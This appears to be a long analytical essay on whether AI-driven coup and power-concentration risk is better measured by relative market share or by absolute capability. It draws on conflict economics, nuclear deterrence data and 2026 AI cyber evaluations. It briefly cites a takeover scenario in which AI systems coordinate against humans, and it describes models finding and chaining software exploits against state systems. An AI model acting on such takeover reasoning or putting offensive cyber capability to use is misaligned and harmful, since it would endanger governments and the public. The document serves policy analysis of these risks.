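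Karnofsky's reply to the balance-of-power objection doesn't carry over to a human who controls one company's AI. The objection is that no one actor can win if many companies and governments have AI, and he thought it reasonable against many horror stories about military technology. It fails in his scenario because he assumes that AI systems around the world, including the ones people use for protection, coordinate against humans, so all that matters is the number and resources of AI systems compared with those of humans. A human who controls one company's AI has only that company's copies, and the other companies' copies work for somebody else. Karnofsky's essay therefore supports the premise that some level of capability is enough, but not the premise that it makes no difference how many others have reached it.

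### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI has used absolute thresholds since December 2023. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Before OpenAI releases a model at the High level, it must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. For a model at the Critical level, it needs them during development.

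A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- With suitable tools and no human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them, at all levels of severity.
- Given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

Neither condition refers to OpenAI's competitors, so a model that meets either condition is Critical even if five other companies have better models. OpenAI's reason for choosing this level is also close to the concern about defeating a state. OpenAI warns of catastrophe caused by "unilateral actors, hacking military or industrial systems".

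On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra, now called GPT-6 Astra, was Critical. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, making it the first model to receive this rating. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them so that opening a file in the browser let Astra run commands on the underlying computer. It also found flaws in a hardened operating system that let it go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine.

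OpenAI also tested Astra on 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The flaws were recent enough that Astra was unlikely to have seen them in training. During the test, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI is disclosing to V8's maintainers.

Because of the threshold, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

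A Critical rating implies some power over a state, but far less than a coup would require. Governments use browsers and operating systems too, so a person with unrestricted access to Astra could probably break into many official computers, steal secrets and disrupt services. In 2025, Forethought judged that military systems were not yet autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to make a coup possible. An intruder in an army's network can send a false order to a human platoon, but the platoon can telephone to check it. An attack also stops working once somebody repairs the flaw it exploits.

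A model rated Critical can still fail against well-defended systems. GPT-6 Cyber, a variant of Astra for approved security professionals, is also rated Critical. According to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*, an Italian account of OpenAI's safety report, it failed against fully hardened targets in a test called FrontierCyber and solved none of the 15 hardest cases. Astra solved 96 of the test's 288 challenges. A government's most sensitive military networks should resemble those hardest cases more than a browser, though not every government will have secured its networks that well.

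The rating also applies to a model rather than to the person who might use it in a coup. The same model gives much less power to an outside tester with limited access than to an executive who could have the safeguards removed. The 2025 framework does require protection at the Critical level against malicious people both inside and outside the company. The September announcement describes defences against malicious users and against Astra exceeding its instructions, but none specifically against OpenAI's own leaders.

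OpenAI once had a threshold much closer to the power to override institutions. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated a model Critical in persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. OpenAI thought such a model would be "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". The company dropped the category in 2025 because persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. By that definition, a bloodless coup that left the economy intact might not count as severe harm.

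OpenAI planned to deal with persuasion through other rules, including bans on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, replies that society could not cope with persuasion at the old Critical level even if it knew in advance and tried. The review has the better argument, because the bans restrain customers, but with a threshold OpenAI's board and the public would also have learned when the company itself had acquired the ability.

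### The hidden reference opponent

OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on what counts as "hardened". A system that counts as hardened in 2026 may look easy to attack by the standards of 2030, after defenders have used AI to find and repair flaws. OpenAI plans to give trusted defenders wide access to defensive tools. If defenders use these tools well, a future model as capable as Astra may no longer count as Critical.

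Critics can extend this into an objection to the whole absolute view, since the power needed to defeat a state also depends on that state's defences. The EA Forum entry gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not today. Sotala concedes that the level at which biological warfare capability becomes dangerous depends on how well the world can defend against it.

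IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis of how China might react to an American lead in superintelligence, argues that there is no discrete threshold. The United States would not automatically become supreme by reaching superintelligence a week before China. The outcome depends on the size of the gap, and China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI always remains nearly as good.

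The objection is correct as a matter of logic. Write A for an actor's capability and D(t) for the capability needed to defeat the reference opponent, meaning the state or institution the threshold is about, at date t. The actor is dangerous when

A ≥ D(t)

and D(t) moves. But D(t) is still not the same as the rivals' share. If ten more companies reach the leader's level, its share falls at once, while D(t) rises only if the state gets those companies' AI into its own defences.

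How quickly D(t) changes depends on the opponent. China has leading AI developers of its own, so its defences could improve almost as fast as American AI does, and IAPS is right that a fixed level would be uninformative in that case. A small country without an AI industry will probably improve its defences more slowly. Courts and electoral commissions may hardly improve theirs, because those defences depend on officials' willingness to say no.

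To set a practical threshold, a regulator can answer the objection by measuring the opponent's capability in a specific year. The test then becomes A ≥ D(2026), where D(2026) is a fixed quantity. Economists do something similar when they compare output across decades in the prices of a single year. OpenAI already uses baselines of this kind elsewhere in its framework. It judges whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon by comparison with the tools available in 2021, and it measures the acceleration of AI research against the pace of progress in 2024.

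Such tests are fairly easy to repeat with software. OpenAI chose its 20 flaws in V8 from those disclosed between June and August 2026, so testers could try next year's models on the same versions of V8. An army can't be preserved in this way, so a defence ministry would need a written description of its forces, networks and chain of command on the chosen date. It would then have to run war games against that description, and the results would depend partly on the players' judgement. For institutions, the ministry could record how many officials and soldiers would have to cooperate with an illegal order on that date, and then ask how many of them AI could replace.

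A test fixed at one date can later become too strict or too lax. Suppose a state's defences in 2026 fail against 100 units of capability, and the regulator sets its alarm there. By 2028, the state has improved its networks, and its defences now fail only at 150. A company with 120 units sets off the alarm although it would lose, and this false alarm leads to some unnecessary inspections and delays. Suppose instead that the state has replaced most of its soldiers with robots that share one software flaw, so that its defences fail at 70. A company with 80 units could then win without setting off the alarm.

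Failing to warn of a real danger is by far the worse error, and a state can cause it just by modernising its army. A regulator should recalculate the level whenever the armed forces or the civil service automate an important function, not only every few years. Between recalculations, a level based on an old reference date errs on the side of caution as long as defences have improved since then.

A company that writes its own threshold can also change it. In 2023, OpenAI defined Critical cyber capability as the ability to find and exploit flaws across all software projects, or to carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal. By 2025, "all software projects" had become "many hardened real-world critical systems", which made the threshold stricter because a model could reach it more easily. The tests on one browser and one operating system would not have shown that Astra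 could exploit all software. But the 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases an equally capable system without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI announces the change, judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than that developer. OpenAI's obligations at the Critical level can therefore depend on competitors, although the definition of the level does not. In August 2026, as Astra approached that level, Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again.

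## How relative and total capability decide a conflict

People who measure danger by share and people who measure it by absolute capability disagree partly about what wins a conflict. If only proportions matter, a leader with 600 units of capability against 400 has the same chance of winning as one with 60 against 40. If the size of the gap matters, the bigger leader has a much better chance, even though both have a 60% share.

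Economists study conflicts with contest success functions, formulas that convert each side's resources into its chance of winning. They apply them to lawsuits, strikes and election campaigns as well as wars. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares two families of these formulas, one based on the ratio between the sides' resources and the other on the difference.

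### The ratio form and the difference form

In the ratio form, side i has resources cᵢ and wins with probability

pᵢ = cᵢ^m / (c₁^m + c₂^m + … + cₙ^m)

The exponent m is the decisiveness of the conflict, meaning how strongly an advantage in resources raises a side's chance of winning. If m is 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources. If m is 2, resources of 60 against 40 count as 3,600 against 1,600, and the stronger side wins 69% of the time. Multiplying everyone's resources by ten doesn't change these chances, because 10^m cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction.

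In the difference form, with two sides, the first side wins with probability

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(c₁ − c₂)))

Here e is about 2.718, and k sets how much each unit of the gap counts. Suppose k is 0.01. With 60 against 40, the gap is 20, so the exponent is −0.2 and the stronger side wins 55% of the time. With 600 against 400, the gap is 200, the exponent is −2, and the stronger side wins 88% of the time.

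| Formula | 60 against 40 | 600 against 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, m = 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ratio, m = 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Ratio, m = 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Difference, k = 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

A regulator who caps the leader's share at 60% therefore doesn't know how much safety the cap provides. If the difference form is right, the leader starts with little better than even odds and becomes a strong favourite as total capability grows, even if it stays within the cap. If the ratio form is right and m is 4, the leader is a strong favourite from the start.

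Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit something like an ideal battlefield, where the ground is the same everywhere, both sides have full information and weapons never lose their effectiveness. The difference form fits better when the weaker side has places to hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. An attempt to seize a country looks more like the second case, because the plotters would have to find and control people throughout it and could not be sure how the army would react.

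In the ratio form, a side that commits nothing always loses to an opponent that commits anything at all. In the difference form, that side still has a 27% chance of winning against an opponent that commits 100 units, if k is 0.01. Hirshleifer thought this reasonable, because even an unopposed victor has to use resources to find and extract the spoils.

But the difference form supports the absolute view only if k stays the same as total capability grows. If everyone has ten times as many units and each unit counts for a tenth as much, k falls to 0.001, and the leader with 600 units against 400 again has a 55% chance of winning. This could happen if both sides spend their extra capability on defences that cancel out much of the other's attack.

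Hirshleifer also liked the difference form for military conflict because he thought an army gains most when it goes from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger. In the difference form, an extra unit always adds most when the sides are equal, whereas in the ratio form it adds most when the army is still smaller than its enemy. For example, if m is 2 and the enemy has 100 units, an extra unit adds most when the army has about 58.

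When m is very high, a side's chance of winning also rises sharply around equality. If m is 20, raising one side from 95 units to 105 against an opponent with 100 raises its chance of winning from 26% to 73%. In the extreme case, which Hirshleifer identified with the engineer Frederick Lanchester's equations of combat, the larger force is certain to win. If conflicts between AI systems have a very high m, a regulator would get little warning from watching either a share or a total rise slowly, because one small increase would add almost all the danger.

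### Why the opponent matters more than the formula

The ratio form supports measuring relative share only if the leader's opponents are the other holders of AI. In the earlier example, the leader goes from 50 units out of 100 to 300 units out of 1,000. Its rivals have 30 and 20 units at the early date, and 250, 250 and 200 at the later date. Suppose a government without much AI has defences worth 100 units at both dates. The table gives the leader's chance of winning, using m = 2 for the ratio form and k = 0.01 for the difference form.

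| The leader's opponents | Ratio, early | Ratio, later | Difference, early | Difference, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each rival fighting for itself | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| All rivals united | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| The government alone | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.88 |

Both formulas give the same result as a simple comparison of units when the opponent is a lone government or a united group of rivals. They give different results only in a free-for-all, so a regulator should find out who would fight before arguing over which formula is right.

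Resources also affect a conflict only if an actor commits them to it. In *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, Caruso describes a model by Hirshleifer in which two sides divide their resources between production and fighting over their combined output. Each side's share of that output equals its share of the total resources spent on fighting, which is the ratio form with m at 1. A richer side loses more production by fighting, while a poorer side can gain more by seizing output than by producing it.

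If the two sides have 60 and 40 units, each does best by putting a quarter of the combined total, or 25 units, into fighting. Together they produce 50 units' worth of goods and get 25 each, so the side with 60% of the resources ends up with half the income, which Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. If they have 600 and 400 units, these amounts are ten times as large, and the split is still even.

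Fighting does less to even out the two sides' shares of output once one side has more than three times the other's resources, because the poorer side is already putting everything it has into the fight. If the resources are 80 and 20, the poorer side puts all 20 into fighting, and the richer side's best reply is to put in about 25. The richer side then gets 55% of the output, still far below its 80% share of the resources.

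An AI company that rents most of its computers to customers is like the richer side. Unless it is willing to cut off those customers, its share of compute overstates its share of fighting power, while a much smaller developer could commit everything it has to an attack. But the paradox depends on low decisiveness, and it is little help in analysing a case where a chief executive can switch a whole data centre from customers' work to his own in an afternoon.

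### When several armed actors can coexist

Analyzing a single contest doesn't show what happens if the winner uses its gains to fight again. Even a small lead could then grow until one actor has everything. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, asked when this does not happen. He used "anarchy" to mean a situation in which everyone can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. His examples include Chicago gangs during Prohibition and states competing for the world's resources.

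He gave two conditions for anarchy to last. Decisiveness must be low enough that fighting has strongly diminishing returns, and each party's income must stay above the minimum it needs to survive.

Decisiveness (m) affects whether an early lead grows or shrinks over repeated fighting. Suppose two sides fight in rounds and commit all their resources to each one. Instead of giving each side's chance of winning, the ratio form now gives its share of total resources after the round. If m is 2, a side that starts with 60% has 69% after one round, 84% after two, 96% after three and nearly everything after four. If m is 0.5, its share falls to 55%, then 53%, then 51%. If m is exactly 1, its share stays at 60%. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, likewise concluded that one side will probably dominate in the long run unless decisiveness is relatively low, because each success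 makes further success easier.

Multiplying both sides' resources by ten doesn't change this calculation. Total resources matter for the other condition, because an AI developer that can't pay for its next training run drops out even if nobody attacks it. Growth in the whole industry therefore helps small developers survive only if their income rises faster than the cost of staying competitive.

The condition on decisiveness may be too strict for groups of people. According to Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, coexistence in Hirshleifer's model breaks down suddenly above a certain level of decisiveness, which is greater than 1. That model treats each group as a single actor, but each member of a group would like the others to do the fighting. Hausken accounted for this and found that groups could coexist even at high decisiveness, although the balance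 became easier to upset.

AI could remove this source of stability. A company whose AI does the planning, hacking and guarding has fewer members who might leave the fighting to others, so it is closer to the single actor in Hirshleifer's model. A contest between companies could therefore become less stable as they automate, even if their number and shares stay the same.

Coexistence in these models still involves fighting, or at least arming. Hirshleifer's 1989 paper examines whether both sides might commit nothing. In the ratio form they never will, because two sides that commit nothing split the prize equally, but the first to commit even a tiny amount takes all of it. In the difference form, a tiny amount gains only a tiny advantage, so peace can last.

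Suppose the prize is worth V and each unit of fighting effort costs 1. Starting from peace, the first unit brings an expected gain of about kV/4. Neither side has a reason to arm if that gain is no greater than the cost, that is, if kV is at most 4. In Hirshleifer's example, k is 0.04 and the prize is worth 100, so kV is exactly 4, and each side keeps half of the prize without fighting. If the prize were worth 400, the expected gain from the first unit would be four times its cost. Control of a country is a very valuable prize, so k would have to be tiny for this kind of peace to hold.

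One side may also give up. Hirshleifer considered a prize worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, again with k at 0.04. The side that values it more commits about 66 units and gets 93% of the prize, while the other does best by committing nothing and keeps 7%. Both sides are equally good at fighting, so neither relative share nor absolute capability would have predicted this result. An official who could resist a coup but would gain little personally from stopping it may be in the same position as the side that gives up.

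### When attack and defence grow together

Attacking and defending are different tasks, but the formulas above treat the two sides alike. The offence-defence balance is how many resources a successful attack takes compared with a successful defence. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models (*How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, 2019), increasing both sides' investment in the same proportion first helps the attacker and then, as investment keeps growing, helps the defender.

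One of their examples concerns zero-days, software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker makes enough effort to find A of them, and the defender makes enough to find and repair D of them. If neither can find more than N, the attacker can expect to end up with

zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

The fraction (N − D)/N is the chance that the defender has missed a particular flaw. In the next table, there are 1,000 flaws and the attacker always has 60% of the total effort. In the last two rows, the attacker has enough effort to find more than 1,000 flaws, so A is capped at 1,000.

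| Attacker's effort | Defender's effort | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 58 |
| 600 | 400 | 360 |
| 1,200 | 800 | 200 |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | 0 |

At first, both sides find only a few of the flaws, and mostly different ones, so more searching gives the attacker more ways in. Eventually the defender has found so many that the attacker rarely finds one that still works. The same 60% share gives the attacker 360 usable flaws at one level of effort and none at another.

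Ground invasions work similarly. An army that defends a long border with few soldiers has to leave gaps, and an attacker can concentrate its forces at one of them. The attacker loses this advantage once the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border densely, because only so many attackers can usefully fight in one place. The Allies landed in Normandy in 1944 after misleading the Germans about where they would come ashore. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that much larger forces on both sides might have let the Germans defend all the likely beaches, while much smaller ones might have left the Allies with too few troops to achieve their aims inland.

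The zero-day model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides search independently. If both use similar AI, they may often find the same flaws, which would help the defender. But software changes constantly, and the defender gains a long-run advantage only if it finds flaws faster than programmers create them. The defender also has to install the repairs. A government that takes a year to update its computers may still be open to flaws that AI has already fixed.

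In 2019, human experts could still find flaws that automated tools missed. AI has since become much better at finding flaws, as Astra's discoveries in a hardened browser show, but nobody knows how many remain in the software that governments use. We therefore can't use the model to predict whether the next tenfold increase in everyone's capability will help attackers or defenders, though it does show that neither a constant share nor a growing total is enough to tell.

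A balance that favours attack might not be equally bad for everyone. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they have to arm heavily to deter each other and any war is large. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and does little damage. This doesn't reassure someone worried about a coup, because a quick seizure of power with little damage is what they want to prevent.

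### Nuclear weapons and the value of having more

Actors can use their strength without fighting. *Economics of Conflict*, an overview of this research, notes that arming can serve as a bargaining tool and a deterrent. Nuclear weapons offer the best evidence on whether relative numbers still matter in such bargaining once each side can destroy the other.

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, tried to set an absolute level of nuclear capability that would be enough for deterrence. His criterion, assured destruction, required the United States to be able to inflict unacceptable damage on the Soviet Union even after a surprise attack. In 1965 he suggested that this meant killing a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and destroying about two-thirds of Soviet industry. By 1968 he had lowered the figures to a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of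 industry.

In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked for McNamara, gave estimates of the damage that different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do if they reached the Soviet Union.

| Warheads that arrive | Population killed | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |

Going from 400 warheads to 800 adds one percentage point to industrial damage. On this reasoning, a country that can reliably deliver 400 warheads gains little from delivering more, and it should not worry much if its opponent has twice as many. The opponent's extra warheads matter only if they help it destroy the country's warheads before launch or intercept them in flight.

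Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argued that the numbers of nuclear weapons still matter. He described nuclear crises as competitions in taking risks, in which the side that would suffer less in a nuclear war can take more risks. His data on crises between nuclear powers from 1945 to 2001 contain 52 observations, one for each side of 26 pairs of opponents. The side with more nuclear weapons achieved its basic goals in 14 of 26 cases (54%), compared with 4 of 26 (15%) for the side with fewer.

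Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about coercion. They studied more than 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or face military force. About 20% of threats by nuclear states succeeded, compared with about 32% of threats by other states. After adjusting for other differences between the cases, they found no evidence that nuclear weapons made threats more effective.

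They explained that a threat is more likely to work if the state making it could simply take what it is demanding, or could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing things intact, and using them would do enormous harm to the user.

The two studies measured slightly different things. Kroenig compared nuclear powers with each other and counted a state as successful if it achieved its goals, which might only have been to keep what it already had. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted whether a target gave in to a demand, and many of their targets had no nuclear weapons. In those cases the nuclear state had all the warheads and still did not reliably get what it demanded.

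Neither result is very secure. Some of Kroenig's 26 pairs come from the same crisis, so they are not 26 independent tests, and judging a few of the outcomes differently would change the percentages considerably. The lower success rate among nuclear states in the other study may partly reflect harder demands. A powerful state may get easy concessions without an open threat, which leaves only the hard cases in the data.

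The evidence somewhat supports the idea that a relative advantage helps a state in a test of resolve, but it does not show that the advantage lets the state dictate terms. Assured destruction may prevent conquest even if it doesn't make the two sides equal in every dispute.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI capability has no unit comparable to the nuclear warhead. Nuclear powers can count warheads, and a one-megaton warhead does about as much damage whoever owns it. But a better algorithm can quickly make the same computers far more capable, and 1,000 copies of a model that can't break into a network may be less useful than one copy of a model that can. Nor has anyone fought the conflicts needed to estimate m or k for AI. The formulas show how conclusions follow from assumptions, but a regulator can't use them to calculate a threshold.

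AI might also be better at coercion than nuclear weapons. A force of small drones could take a parliament building without destroying it, and a hacker could shut down a tax office with little harm or risk to the attacker. AI threats might therefore meet both conditions that Sechser and Fuhrmann thought nuclear threats failed to meet. Their finding that nuclear weapons add little to a threat is only weak evidence that AI would add little.

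The more serious problem is that AI could undermine retaliation itself. pimpale points out that mutual deterrence works only if the victim's leaders survive and are willing to strike back, enough of its weapons survive, and the retaliation hurts the attacker in a way it cares about. An attacker could defeat deterrence by killing the leaders, destroying all the missiles and submarines in a first strike, or protecting its own population with shelters and missile defences.

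A lead in AI could take away a capability that had looked absolute. Suppose a country has 1,000 one-megaton warheads and expects 40% of them to survive an attack and reach their targets. Those 400 warheads are more than enough to meet McNamara's later criterion. Now suppose an opponent uses AI to find the country's submarines and mobile missiles, so that only 10% get through. The country still has 1,000 warheads but can deliver only 100, which on the estimates above would kill 15% of the Soviet population, less than McNamara's minimum of a fifth.

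That does not make the relative view right in general, because not every lead would have this effect. An opponent might be twice as good at finding submarines and still miss most of them. The opponent would need a lead large enough to find nearly all of them at once, and a defender could respond by building more submarines, hiding them better or keeping some weapons under a separate command.

Within a country, retaliation offers much less protection. A government can threaten another state's cities, but it can hardly threaten to bomb its own capital to deter a general or the head of an AI company from seizing power. pimpale also distinguishes capabilities that an actor can reveal and still use from those that work only in secret. Announcing its nuclear weapons helps a state deter attack. A company that builds a drone army has to hide it, because the government could act against the drones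 if it knew about them. But while the drones stay hidden, the government can't deter the company from using them.

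## Cases where the two measures disagree

A regulator can apply both measures to particular actors and see where they disagree, even though nobody can yet put numbers into the formulas for a conflict over AI. In the table below, a high share includes a long lead over the nearest rival, and high absolute capability means enough to defeat or override a stated opponent.

| | Low absolute capability | High absolute capability |
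|---|---|---|
| High share | Only the share alarm is on (GPT-4 in 2023) | Both alarms are on |
| Low share | Both alarms are off | Only the capability alarm is on (a small developer facing a weak state) |

The choice of measure matters only when one measure indicates danger and the other does not. An actor's place in the table depends on which opponent is chosen and can change within weeks, as rivals catch up or the opponent repairs its defences.

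### A long lead with little danger

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one score, and according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 then led it for roughly a year. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

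A regulator required to act whenever a lead exceeded six months would have acted on GPT-4 in 2023 and on no model since. GPT-4 was one of the weakest leading models of the period and could do very little against a state. The rule would have missed the strongest, Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested AI on hacking tasks since 2023. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

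The absolute measure gets this case right. Someone who prefers the relative measure could reply that the alarm was a sensible early warning, because OpenAI might have stayed a year ahead until its models became dangerous. That worry was fair in 2023 and justified watching the company, but it hardly justified putting its models under outside control.

OpenAI's year at the top also overstates how far ahead it was for most of that year. When GPT-4 came out, the nearest rival was about 12 months from matching it. By September 2023 that rival was only about six months behind, unless OpenAI had something better that it hadn't released. The index also counts a rival as having caught up only when it releases its model, which leaves out any months of internal use before that.

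### A small share against one target

A share threshold can miss a danger when an actor needs to beat only one weak opponent. Suppose AI capability worldwide totals 10,000 units, a company has 200, and 100 are enough to overcome a small state's defences. The company's share is only 2%, far too low to concern a competition authority, but it has twice the capability it needs to overcome those defences.

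The relative measure would be right if the holders of the other 9,800 units came to the state's aid in time. They might, since the state may have a powerful ally, or a foreign software company may run its email and could lock an intruder out. But the ally first has to find out what is happening and decide whom to help. That is harder if a president is using AI to override his own courts, because the official who speaks for the country abroad probably works for him.

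How easily a state can be overpowered depends on more than its size and wealth. A state is more vulnerable if it lacks the staff to keep its software up to date, if its payments and tax records depend on a few servers, or if its army is already divided. A fairly rich country could have all three problems.

A faction inside a government is the more extreme case, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. Suppose a colonel controls 30 units of military AI in the capital. Forces loyal to the government have 10 units there, and the rest of the army has 60 in distant bases. The colonel has 0.3% of the world's AI, 30% of the army's and 75% of the capital's. If the coup will be over by morning, only the last figure is much help in judging his chances.

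Somebody who wants to keep the relative measure can therefore choose the comparison group by who could intervene in time. A defence ministry could do this by mapping which units can reach the parliament within, say, six hours. This version is close to an absolute measure, because it compares the colonel with the people he would have to fight. It still leaves out police and soldiers who have no AI, though the colonel's chances depend partly on whether they shoot.

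### A brief exclusive lead

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would instead use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software would also get access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

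By then the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times.

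Anthropic's case for restricting the model was about timing. The company expected similar capabilities to spread before long, possibly to actors who would not deploy them safely. Programmers need time to write a repair, test it and persuade users to install it, while an attacker can use a flaw as soon as he has a working method. If everyone had received the model on the same day, attackers would have had a head start.

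AISI tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploration to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But the network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

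In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared to have caught up with the earlier version of Mythos Preview, but not with a newer one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, while the newer Mythos Preview, tested in the same round, finished it in 6 of 10. The newer version also finished a different simulated network, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of comparisons, so the gap between 3 and 6 is weak evidence by itself.

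Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives better evidence that GPT-5.5 had matched only an early version of Mythos. It combines about fifteen sets of cyber tests, most of which measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. The version of Mythos that Glasswing's partners received was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the same trend.

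That puts the partners' version very roughly four months beyond GPT-5.5. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model with a four-month lead can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long (2^(4/4.7)). Whether that ratio would trigger an alarm based on relative share depends on the regulator's threshold, but with any sensible threshold, the share measure would have shown more danger in early April than after GPT-5.5 came out.

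By the absolute measure, whether Mythos Preview was dangerous depends on the opponent. It had passed the level needed to break into a weakly defended network, but nobody had shown that it could defeat a state's best-defended systems, let alone keep control of a country. Both assessments stayed the same when GPT-5.5 arrived, though two companies, rather than one, could now break into weakly defended networks.

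The absolute measure looks right for the ministry with the weak network, because the ministry was protected by any repairs it installed and not by a second company having the same ability. Epoch AI counted about 1,500 high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the release. Some of the increase may reflect higher spending on the search, since older models were already good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program.

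Several commentators treated the release as a test of the coup risk that Forethought had described a year earlier. They argued that a tool for finding flaws at scale reduces the number of people needed to paralyse a government at a critical moment. Glasswing limited this danger by giving defenders a head start, but it also let one private company decide which organisations could prepare, and no government was among the launch partners. Some commentators also argued that a long restriction is destabilising, because secret flaws are worth more than public ones and a company with a unique tool becomes a target for anyone who wants to pressure it, infiltrate it or take it over.

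This last argument is a good reason to keep the restricted period short and to check that partners report what they find. It is a weaker reason for immediate general release, which would have been an improvement on a relative measure because it ended Anthropic's exclusive position, but would have done so by giving the same tool to every plotter.

Anthropic loosened the restriction in steps. ForkLog (2026) reports that in June the company released a new model, Fable 5, to all users and, through Glasswing, deployed Mythos 5, which has the same underlying design but fewer safety restrictions. On 6 October, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals.

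How long such a head start lasts depends partly on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that two recent ones performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. One of the two, GLM-5.2 (June 2026), matched Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on the simulated networks.

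If the same delay applied to Mythos Preview, an equally capable open-weight model would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI warns against this inference, because its comparison doesn't show whether open-weight developers can repeat a jump of that size. Early evidence suggests a longer delay. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the American government's testing centre, found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July, performed significantly below the most recent frontier models.

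Once an open-weight model reaches that level, nobody will be able to withdraw it or block its misuse remotely. The relative-share measure would give no warning, because no developer would have an exclusive lead at that level, even though the weakly defended ministry would be in more danger than at any earlier point.

### Capability without a free hand

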